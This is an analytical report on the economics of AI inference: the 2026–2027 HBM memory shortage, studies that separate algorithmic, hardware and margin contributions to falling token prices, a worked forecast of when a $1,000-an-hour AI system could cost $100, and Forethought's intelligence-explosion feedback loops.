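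The makers disagree about when the shortage will end. Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and last into 2028, while SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Both earn more when buyers fear running out, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Deposits in the long-term contracts are better evidence of demand than a forecast alone, but buyers' plans could change. 이 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담"*, notes that the new governor-elect of Texas has promised to pause permits for new data centres, which could reduce orders from 2028.

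Supply is slow to respond because new factories take years to build and each generation of HBM uses more silicon. Samsung says HBM4E and HBM5 dies will be larger than earlier ones and have more metal layers, so a factory gets fewer of them from each wafer. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for production lines. According to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), ordinary server memory began to earn more per wafer than HBM in early 2026, which gave makers less reason to switch lines to HBM at the old prices.

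SK hynix is also hedging against a glut. It will build the shells of its new factories early but fit them out in phases as demand develops, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

Nvidia has responded by planning shorter stacks. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports that Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, will use eight memory dies per stack instead of the 12 in an earlier design. A shorter stack has the same number of pins, so it can be just as fast, but it holds less. If Rubin's own stacks shrank from 12 dies to eight, each GPU would hold 192 gigabytes, and the weights of Kimi K3 at 4.5 bits would need nine GPUs instead of six. Larger dies could restore part of the lost capacity, as SK hynix expects with HBM4E.

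### What dearer memory adds to an hour of computing

HBM was getting more expensive before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of older DDR4 memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. They attribute HBM's price increase to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser dies.

The market research firm TrendForce expects a much larger increase for 2027, with the average price of HBM rising 121%. Citing the Korea Economic Daily, Hart (2026) reports in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* that a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could go from $600 to $1,300, or about $36 a gigabyte. No maker publishes its prices, but the investment bank Cantor heard similar ones at an industry event in August. It put SK hynix's HBM4 at $32 a gigabyte for Nvidia and $40 for AMD, according to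 박 (2026) in *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*.

At Hart's figures, the memory in a Rubin GPU would cost $5,600 more. In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, so

*added cost per hour = added purchase price × 0.24 ÷ 8,760*

The effect depends on how much of the increase the chip's maker passes on. The table compares the effect with Ibarra and colleagues' July estimate of $3.57 an hour for a Rubin GPU, assuming that estimate used the 2026 memory price.

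| What the chip's maker does | Added purchase price | Added cost per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs half of the rise | $2,800 | $0.08 | 2% |
| Passes on the whole rise | $5,600 | $0.15 | 4% |
| Raises its price enough to keep a 75% margin | $22,400 | $0.61 | 17% |

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that the company was arranging to share the increase with customers, which suggests that one of the first two rows applies to AMD. Nvidia has more power over its prices. If it kept its margin, Rubin's tokens at moderate speeds would cost about 78% as much as a GB200's, up from two-thirds, so memory would take up a third of the saving from the new generation. This calculation leaves out the ordinary memory in the same servers, which has also become more expensive. Owners of installed chips don't pay these increases, so they reduce the saving from new hardware but not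 the saving from software.

### Proposed alternatives

Ma and Patterson propose four ways to relieve the limits on decode but give no launch dates. The dates in the table assume that a company starts designing a suitable accelerator in early 2027 and needs the usual two and a half to three years, with extra time for stacked memory because it is harder to cool.

| Proposal | Main benefit | State in late 2026 | Earliest large-scale use |
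|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | about 10 times HBM's capacity | in SK hynix's medium- to long-term plans | 2029–2030 |
| Processing near memory | 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt | on sale for ordinary memory, research for HBM | 2029–2030 with HBM |
| Memory stacked on logic | much higher bandwidth | research designs | after 2030 |
| Faster interconnect | shorter waits between chips | partly on sale in network switches | next rack generation |

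High-bandwidth flash stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes and read 1,638 gigabytes a second, the same speed as an HBM4 stack that holds 48 gigabytes. Repeated writing wears flash out, so it could store a model's weights but not its constantly changing KV cache. Two stacks could hold all of DeepSeek R1's weights, but reading them would take 0.2 seconds, so each user in a large batch would get only about five tokens a second.

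Processing near memory moves some of the arithmetic to small processors beside the memory. Ma and Patterson prefer this to putting processors inside the memory dies, which is faster but requires splitting a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes in software. Marvell already offers a device that attaches processors to ordinary memory. One version for HBM would put the arithmetic in the base die. This would at least halve the power used to move data but leave the bandwidth unchanged.

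Stacking memory directly on the processor raises bandwidth because the connections can cover the whole surface of the die. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) reports 110,000 connections per square millimetre and a 77% to 83% cut in the energy to read each bit. Heat is the main difficulty. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) models an H100-like GPU with three times the usual bandwidth and notes that overheating could cut the memory to 73% of its rated speed, reducing the bandwidth gain to 2.2 times. Designs such as *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) are still research proposals.

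Faster interconnect is the closest to ready. Nvidia's switches can already combine partial results as data passes through them. Ma and Patterson also suggest networks with fewer steps between chips, and chips that keep small incoming messages in on-chip memory.

### What more bandwidth would gain

Davies and colleagues modelled HBM4 and stacked memory while keeping the processor's arithmetic speed fixed. For Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, generating each token requires reading 405 gigabytes of weights, at one byte per weight, and waiting for three network exchanges in each of 126 layers. The table applies their formula to one user with a short input, at two network delays.

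| Memory | Bandwidth per processor die (GB/s) | Tokens/s with 1.5-microsecond delay | Tokens/s with 0.2-microsecond delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, as in Blackwell | 4,000 | 736 | 1,154 |
| HBM4, as in Rubin | 9,600 | 1,115 | 2,468 |
| HBM4, as modelled | 18,000 | 1,346 | 3,978 |
| Stacked memory | 30,000 | 1,487 | 5,523 |

The paper reports 776 for the first row. At the longer delay, stacked memory has 7.5 times the bandwidth of HBM3E but only doubles the speed, because the chips spend most of each step waiting for each other. Also cutting the delay would raise the speed to 7.5 times today's starting point. The modelled HBM4 is also optimistic, since Rubin shares its 19,200 gigabytes a second between two large processor dies.

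Stacked memory holds much less data than HBM4. Davies and colleagues assume 36 gigabytes per chip, compared with 192 for HBM4. Serving 32 users of the same model with 64,000 tokens of context each takes 881 gigabytes, which requires at least 25 chips with stacked memory or five with HBM4. They conclude that larger gains for all kinds of service need both capacity and bandwidth, and that exceeding 10,000 tokens a second per user would also need new algorithms.

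### Whether leaner software has eased the shortage

Software now needs much less memory for the same work, yet HBM prices are rising and buyers want twice as much as SK hynix can deliver. Larger models and longer inputs have used up much of the saving. At 4.5 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs about 1,575 gigabytes, 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek R1 at eight bits. R1 needs a fifth as much cache per token as Mistral Large 2, but an R1 request with 100,000 tokens of context still needs nearly ten times as much cache as a Mistral request with 2,048 tokens.

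These comparisons don't prove that leaner software caused the extra demand. Training and a growing number of users also add to demand, and nobody can observe how severe the shortage would have been without compression. Cheaper long contexts probably encouraged developers to build agents that use them. SK hynix treats the growth of KV caches as a new market and is developing products for it.

SK hynix expects the total market for ordinary and high-bandwidth memory to grow by about 25% in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Production of AI chips has been doubling every year, and chipmakers can keep up that rate only by taking memory from phones and computers or by using less of it per chip. The shortage has already affected other buyers, and Samsung expects smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

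The shortage makes memory-saving software more valuable to a single provider. Halving the size of the weights and caches lets a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes hold what would otherwise take 576. The eight extra memory stacks this avoids would cost $4,800 at the 2026 price and $10,400 at the price Hart gives for 2027.

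## Checking the split against the history of prices

In the engineering evidence, most of the recent savings come from software and training, but that evidence covers only selected chips and models. Prices cover the whole market but combine the effects of software, retrained models, new chips and changing profit margins. Researchers have tried to separate these effects statistically, which gives a check on the engineering evidence.

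### How fast prices fell at a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses archived price pages from April 2024 to November 2025 to find the lowest price any provider charged for each model. It multiplies these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests, according to Epoch AI's benchmark records. The result is the cost of running a whole test, which reflects both the price of a model's tokens and how many it needs. The tests are GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

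They then fitted this regression to each test:

*ln(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years + error*

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the cost among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

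For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model if an earlier one had a better score and a lower price, because a customer watching costs would not choose it. They also ran the regression only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All open-weight models |
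|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The SWE-bench estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise of almost 50% a year.

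### From price falls to shares

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues first restrict the sample to open-weight models. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. On the two tests with enough data, open-model prices fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall among all models to shrinking profit margins on closed ones, noting that closed models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA-Diamond suddenly became much cheaper while open models with similar scores did not.

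The second step removes the effect of better chips. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing each year as the year before (1 ÷ 0.7). Dividing 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3, which they report as algorithmic progress of about three times a year.

These factors multiply, so their shares of the total fall have to come from logarithms, which add:

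*share = ln(factor) ÷ ln(total factor)*

On GPQA-Diamond, the logarithms are 1.17 for algorithms, 0.36 for hardware and 0.14 for margins, which add up to 1.67. Algorithms therefore account for 1.17 ÷ 1.67, or 70%, of the total.

| Source of the price fall | GPQA-Diamond: factor | GPQA-Diamond: share | Mock AIME: factor | Mock AIME: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
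| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Margins | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

Excluding margins, algorithms account for 77% of the fall and hardware for 23% on both tests. That agrees with the engineering evidence, but the estimate is less certain than the matching percentages make it look.

Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware figure from outside the data, relying on Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, who described a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. That is a factor of 1.3, equivalent to a 23% fall in cost. Using 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold a year and its share to 83%.

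The statistical uncertainty is larger. After the hardware adjustment, the intervals for algorithmic progress are 1.5- to 6.8-fold on GPQA-Diamond and 1.4- to 7.9-fold on Mock AIME. The choice of models matters even more. Among all open-weight models, prices on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed hardware gain, so the same division would imply that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also build models for other purposes, such as speed or skills these tests don't measure. The threefold yearly figure therefore describes the best models for the money, and the typical model improved more slowly.

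The same group had earlier tried a different way to remove the effect of hardware. In a LessWrong note, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared the prices of old and new open models at nearly the same date in mid-2025. All of them ran on current chips, so differences in price should reflect the models and their software. Their estimates of yearly progress ranged from about 3 or 4 times in a regression to about 12 times when they followed the cheapest models at each score level. This method may overstate progress, because few companies still compete to serve old models. In the group's 2026 data, some old models became more expensive as cheap providers dropped them.

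### Why other estimates are faster or slower

Epoch AI's estimates are higher. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly rate depends on the level of performance, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives Epoch's range as 9 to 900 times a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the yearly fall at 13-fold. This matches an estimate for completed tasks by Emberson and Roodman at Epoch, who look for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

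Zhu's own estimates are much lower. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a scale of model capability estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, and found that the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' prices fell only about 7% a year, so nearly all the improvement came from new models that were more capable for a similar price.

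| Study | What it prices | Which models count | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | a token | cheapest at each score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | a completed task | cheapest route to each level | since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | one run of a test | best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12× |
| Zhu | a token | all listed models with scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

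One reason for the differences is that newer models often use more tokens. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a reasoning model writes four times as many, the price of a task falls only 2.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give this as a reason their figures are lower than Epoch's per-token figures. It can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's later estimate is also for completed tasks and is still 13-fold.

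The estimated rate of decline also depends on the period studied. Gundlach and colleagues started a year later than Epoch, and they think prices may have fallen unusually fast in the first months of a new technology. Zhu's index, which starts later still, fell 2.2-fold between January and December 2025 and then didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when the index first included new models such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 nano. A yearly rate estimated from a few such drops is a poor guide to prices over the next few months.

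How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Zhu's slower figures fit this pattern. The lowest price for a model above the middle of the January 2025 capability range fell 1.6-fold a year, and the lowest price for one above the top quarter fell 2.3-fold. A standard that many models already met in early 2025 had less room to become cheaper than one that only a few expensive models could reach.

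Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but couldn't tell from the data whether it rose or fell. Every confidence interval includes zero change, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The token counts came from one measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The sample also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest cost per task. Zhu's result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold fall Epoch reported.

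All these studies depend on benchmarks to decide which models are equally good. If a cheap new model saw the test questions during training, it can match an older model's score without matching its ability, which makes the price of that ability seem to fall faster than it did. Zhu could check nine benchmarks and found signs consistent with such exposure on six. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in one version of the analysis the yearly price fall shrank from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold because the estimated distances between models had changed.

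### What "algorithms" includes

The threefold yearly gain covers everything except chips and margins. Gundlach and colleagues include better training data, distillation and mixture of experts as well as improvements in serving. Several of these changes need a new training run, so the figure is too broad to show how fast a finished model could get cheaper.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the price of a token in a form that shows the distinction:

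*price per token = (dollars ÷ operation) × (operations ÷ parameter) × (parameters ÷ effective parameter) × (effective parameters ÷ token)*

Effective parameters measure how large the model would have to be without the newer methods. The first term falls when chips improve, the second mostly when serving software improves, and the third mostly when developers learn to train smaller models of the same quality. The formula holds the last term constant. It counts operations, so it works best when arithmetic is the limit and leaves out savings in memory traffic.

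The LessWrong note by Gundlach and colleagues gives some evidence about the sizes of these terms. It tracks the fewest active parameters needed for a given score and, separately, the price per parameter. Among high-scoring models, the price per parameter fell relatively little, so most of the price fall must have come from needing fewer active parameters, which requires training. This is consistent with results on unchanged chips, where software gains were large on new racks and small on mature ones. The note also finds that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Mixture of experts could produce that pattern because it cuts arithmetic but not cache reading.

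Open-weight prices are also an imperfect guide to cost. A provider may sell below cost to win customers, and choosing the lowest price on each date tends to select such offers. If these subsidies grew during the period, part of the threefold gain came from larger discounts rather than lower costs. Closed-model prices can instead understate the fall in cost. If a company's margin widens as much as Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's did, its cost falls by about twice as large a factor as its price.

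Du gives a more extreme split, attributing 103.7% of the fall in cost to software and model design and −0.9% to GPUs. The first figure is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain. Du doesn't show the calculation. A residual of this kind would count narrower profit margins as technical progress, and Du thinks competition sped up the price falls after May 2024. Du also reports that the prices of flagship models hardly fell. But Du defines flagships as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the group.

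### Gains that need both a chip and a model

Some savings have no single source. Four-bit arithmetic needs a chip that can do it and a model that still works well after the rounding. Suppose a model has these costs per million tokens:

| | Eight-bit model | Four-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| New chip | $0.50 | $0.25 |

The old chip gains little from the four-bit model because it can't multiply in four bits. Moving from the eight-bit model on the old chip to the four-bit model on the new one cuts the cost to a quarter. How much of that saving comes from the chip depends on which change is made first.

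| Order | Chip's factor | Software's factor | Chip's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip first | 2.0× | 2.0× | 50% | 50% |
| Four-bit model first | 3.6× | 1.11× | 92% | 8% |

Both rows are correct. Averaging them gives software a 29% share, but the average is only a convention. The right order for a forecast depends on which chips are installed, because changing the software saves ten cents on old chips and 25 cents on new ones.

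Price regressions can't separate such joint gains. Gundlach and colleagues subtract a general trend in chips' performance per dollar and attribute the rest to algorithms. In the earlier comparison of Nvidia's Blackwell racks with Hopper chips, tokens per dollar rose 9.7-fold and basic capacity rose 1.5-fold. This method would therefore attribute a 6.5-fold gain to algorithms, or 82% of the total on a log scale. Much of that gain depended on features of the newer hardware, so Hopper's owners could not have had it. The threefold yearly figure therefore probably overstates what algorithms alone could have saved on the chips in use at the start of the period.

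The unit of measurement can also change the split. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. Correct answers per watt of power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, which they divide into 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better chips. On a log scale, models account for 68% of that gain. Correct answers per joule of energy, which also reflects how long each answer takes, rose 18-fold, with 3.1-fold from models and 5.9-fold from chips. By that measure, the models' share is 39%.

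Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold model gain as similar to their own figure, but it measures a rise in quality, whereas the price studies hold quality fixed and measure the fall in cost. The gain equals the increase in the share of questions answered correctly, from 23.2% to 71.3%. It also covers two years, which makes it about 1.8-fold a year. The chip factor equals the fall in average power, from about 293 watts to 171. Since both the model and the chip changed between the two years, some of that fall may come from the model.

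### Why the newest models cost more to run

While the price of a fixed score was falling, the price of the best available score was rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. These rates are rough because each test had only five to seven record-setting models. Both trends can hold because better scores take more computing. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a higher score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

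Higher spending explains more of the progress on some tests than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores of best-value models improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues compared models with the same running cost. Holding cost constant made much less difference on Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that developers improved models' mathematics and coding partly through reinforcement learning, which can make a model better without making it more expensive to run.

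The first system with a new ability is therefore likely to be expensive, since developers often get there with a larger model that reasons for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model set a record on the reasoning test ARC-AGI in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high inference costs could become a lasting burden, because they recur with every use. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly.

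The price of the $2,000-an-hour AI researcher in the first section would take 2.7 years to reach $100 if it fell threefold each year, about 16 months if it fell tenfold and about ten months if it fell 31-fold. The faster rates come from the highest-scoring models, which a new system would resemble, but they include gains from new chips and shrinking margins. They may also reflect an unusually expensive starting point, if the first model to reach a score uses more computing than the task needs.

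Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has challenged the idea that progress depends on ever greater spending. It estimated the longest tasks that AI models could complete at least half the time for less than a fixed fraction of what a human would cost. By this measure, progress was about as fast as it was without a cost limit. This is consistent with the rising cost of benchmark runs, because the budget grows with the length of the task. If the limit is 10% of the pay of a worker who earns $150 an hour, the budget is $15 for a one-hour task and $150 for a ten-hour one.

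Redwood Research notes a selection effect in this result. Models complete far fewer long tasks than short ones, and probably succeed mostly on the cheap long tasks. The first AI system to handle month-long research projects could therefore be affordable on the projects it finishes but too expensive on the rest.

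## A worked estimate for three months, one year and three years

Suppose an AI system can do a human researcher's work but costs its provider $1,000 an hour to run, all of it for chip time, and a developer wants to know when the same work could cost $100. Ibarra and colleagues give a cost of $3.57 an hour for a Rubin GPU, so one copy of the system uses 280 GPUs, or about four racks. At $100 an hour, it would have to run on 28.

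Every input below is an assumption, with a range based on the evidence in earlier sections. Counting from late November 2026, the three dates are February 2027, November 2027 and November 2029. The answer depends heavily on how well the system already runs, so the estimate covers an untuned system and a tuned one, both on newly delivered Rubin racks. The untuned system uses first-generation software and eight-bit precision, without speculative decoding, and runs at five times its hardware floor. The tuned system already uses most of the finished-model methods and runs at 1.25 times its floor.

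### The size and date of each saving

The sizes in this table are the low and high factors by which each saving could cut the cost over three years.

| Kind of saving | Size | Earliest date | What gates it | Overlap with other rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | untuned 1.2–4.4×, tuned 1.0–1.2× | days to weeks | engineers' time, racks for tests | finished-model methods use the same idle capacity |
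| Finished-model methods | untuned 1.2–2.5×, tuned 1.0–1.3× | days to weeks | long tests of quality | four-bit gains also depend on the chip |
| New training runs | 2.2–17× | weeks for distillation, about three months for a large run | chips for training and experiments | price trends mix these gains with serving gains |
| Next chips | 1.5–4.5× | about a year | wafers, packaging, memory | new chips need new kernels |
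| New factories | 0.85–1.2× | three years or more | construction, lithography machines, power | next chips need the same factories |

For the untuned system, the serving figures come from MLPerf, where Nvidia's GB300 gained between 1.21-fold and 2.77-fold in six months, with an intermediate gain of 1.68-fold. The square roots of these three gains give 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7 for three months. The next MLPerf round brought up to 1.6-fold more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), and 2.77 × 1.6 gives 4.4 for a full year. This figure is generous, because the largest gains in the two rounds may come from different tests. The estimate assumes no serving gains after the first year, since software on the older H200 had stopped improving.

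The finished-model row combines a gain of up to 1.8-fold from multi-token prediction with a gain of up to twofold from moving to four bits. Multiplying them gives 3.6, but both reduce the same waiting time, so the high case uses 2.5.

The training row needs more care, because the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8, includes serving software. Most of it seems to have come from models with fewer active parameters, so the estimate assigns two-thirds of it to training on a log scale:

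*yearly factor from training = 3.2^(2/3) ≈ 2.2*

The same step applied to the ends of the interval gives 1.3 and 3.6. In the estimate, the low and middle rates continue for three years, but the high rate lasts one year and then drops to 2.2. One reason to expect such a slowdown, according to Epoch AI, is that models below some number of parameters are probably too small to be strong general agents, however well developers distil them.

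For chips, the estimate assumes that Rubin's successor improves on Rubin as much as Rubin improved on Blackwell, which was 1.5-fold per dollar at moderate speeds and threefold at high speeds. Newer results suggest that Rubin's gain could be smaller or larger than this. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a 72-GPU Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300. If that compares equal numbers of GPUs, and a GB300 costs about as much per hour as a GB200, the gain per dollar disappears, because a Rubin GPU costs 94% more per hour. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims more than ten times the throughput per watt on work by AI agents. If both GPUs drew the same power, that would be about five times the tokens per dollar, more than the high case allows. But that result, for the model Kimi K3, is preliminary and MLCommons has not yet confirmed it, according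 to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*.

New factories mainly determine how many copies of the system can run. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM supply, by value, in 2025, so a better chip from anyone else would have to compete for the rest. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs researchers expected a chip shortage to last another 12 to 18 months while manufacturers built plants (*AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars*, 2026). Memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the low case, memory stays expensive and raises the hourly cost of a new chip by 17%, which gives a factor of 0.85. The high case of 1.2 is a guess at how far prices might fall once new plants open.

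### The untuned system

Each cell gives the low, middle and high case. The factors in a column multiply.

| Saving | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.2 / 2.0 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 2.0 / 4.4 |
| Finished-model methods | 1.0 / 1.3 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 2.5 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 2.5 |
| New training runs | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 2.2 / 3.6 | 2.2 / 10.6 / 17 |
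| Next chips | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 2.25 / 4.5 |
| New factories | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.85 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| **Total factor** | 1.1 / 2.0 / 4.3 | 1.9 / 9.9 / 119 | 4.0 / 72 / 1,010 |
| **Cost per hour** | $910 / $490 / $230 | $530 / $100 / $8 | $250 / $14 / $1 |

In the middle case, the system's cost falls to $100 after about a year, but only because new chips arrive by then. Without them, it would cost about $150 after a year and reach $100 about six months later. Better serving and methods applied to already trained models, without new training or chips, would leave the cost at $333.

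The outer cases assume that the estimates in every row are off in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, you usually combine them by taking the logarithm of each row's ratio of high to middle, adding the squares and taking the square root. Doing the same for the low side narrows the one-year range from $8–$530 to about $28–$240.

### The tuned system

The tuned system has the same three hardware and training rows, and only its software rows differ. Its serving gains are based on the 1% to 9% improvement that mature serving programs made over four months.

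| Saving | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 1.0 / 1.05 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.2 |
| Finished-model methods | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.3 |
| **Total factor, all five rows** | 1.0 / 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.3 / 4.0 / 17 | 2.8 / 29 / 143 |
| **Cost per hour** | $1,000 / $790 / $590 | $770 / $250 / $59 | $360 / $35 / $7 |

The middle case now reaches $100 after nearly two years instead of one. Without new chips it would take about 32 months.

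| Case | Untuned system reaches $100 | Tuned system reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | after more than three years | after more than three years |
| Middle | after about one year | after nearly two years |
| High | after about six months | after about one year |

Two systems that both cost $1,000 an hour can therefore become cheap a year apart. A forecaster can't tell which date applies from the hourly cost alone, so how far each system's cost is above its hardware floor is one of the most useful things to measure.

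Price history gives similar dates. Epoch AI puts the fall in the cost of a given capability at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cut $1,000 to $100 in 12 to 17 months. In its example, a task first solved for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, if the faster rate holds. In a case Epoch measured directly, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The agreement with the tuned system's fourfold fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training row itself comes from price data.

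The three-month figures could be too low, judging by one recent release. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the price per task of matching GPT-6 Astra's general-index score fell 6.7-fold in under eleven weeks, though part of that drop may come from a smaller profit margin. Another developer that already has a cheaper model in training could also achieve larger cuts than the table shows.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

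The estimate uses rates from recent years, when people did most of the research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what could happen if AI systems did it instead, so that better AI led to still better AI. It describes three such feedback loops, each with a delay before an improvement affects the next round of research. It measures the loops' potential in effective compute, where halving the arithmetic an algorithm needs counts as doubling the available computing.

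| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Room left | Chance that progress accelerates in this loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, data, post-training | about three months to train a new model | about 10¹² | about 50% |
| Chip technology | chip designs and manufacturing methods | many months to adapt factories and make chips | about 10⁶ | about 65% |
| Chip production | number of factories and chips | years to build factories | about 10⁵ | about 80% |

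The delays are consistent with the estimate's dates. Chips that reach customers within a year have already taped out, so an AI researcher that starts work today can't improve them. Forethought expects some delays to be shorter, since developers can fine-tune a finished model in much less than three months. It also thinks better technology could shorten the longer delays.

Progress in a loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could accelerate or slow down. In one of its scenarios, software improves rapidly but stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories.

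Estimates of how much room is left for improvement are much rougher. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an estimate that a human's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations (*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, 2025). They assume that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which leaves a factor of 10⁵ if a computer's operations are as useful as a brain's. They then add a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹² for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. The total is 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, and the midpoint of 10¹³ is slightly above the figure in Forethought's table. Most of this total depends on judgement about how far the brain is from ideal, and they call their work a rough research note.

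That software figure also concerns training efficiency, not the cost of running a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model's inference cost grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. If developers used the whole gain to make models smaller, a 100-fold gain in training efficiency would make inference ten times cheaper, and a 10¹²-fold gain would make it 10⁶ times cheaper. Even that would put the $1,000 system at a tenth of a cent an hour, far beyond anything in the three-year table, though a model that small might not be able to do the work. So when the system reaches $100 depends much more on the speed of progress and the delays than on how much room is left for software gains.

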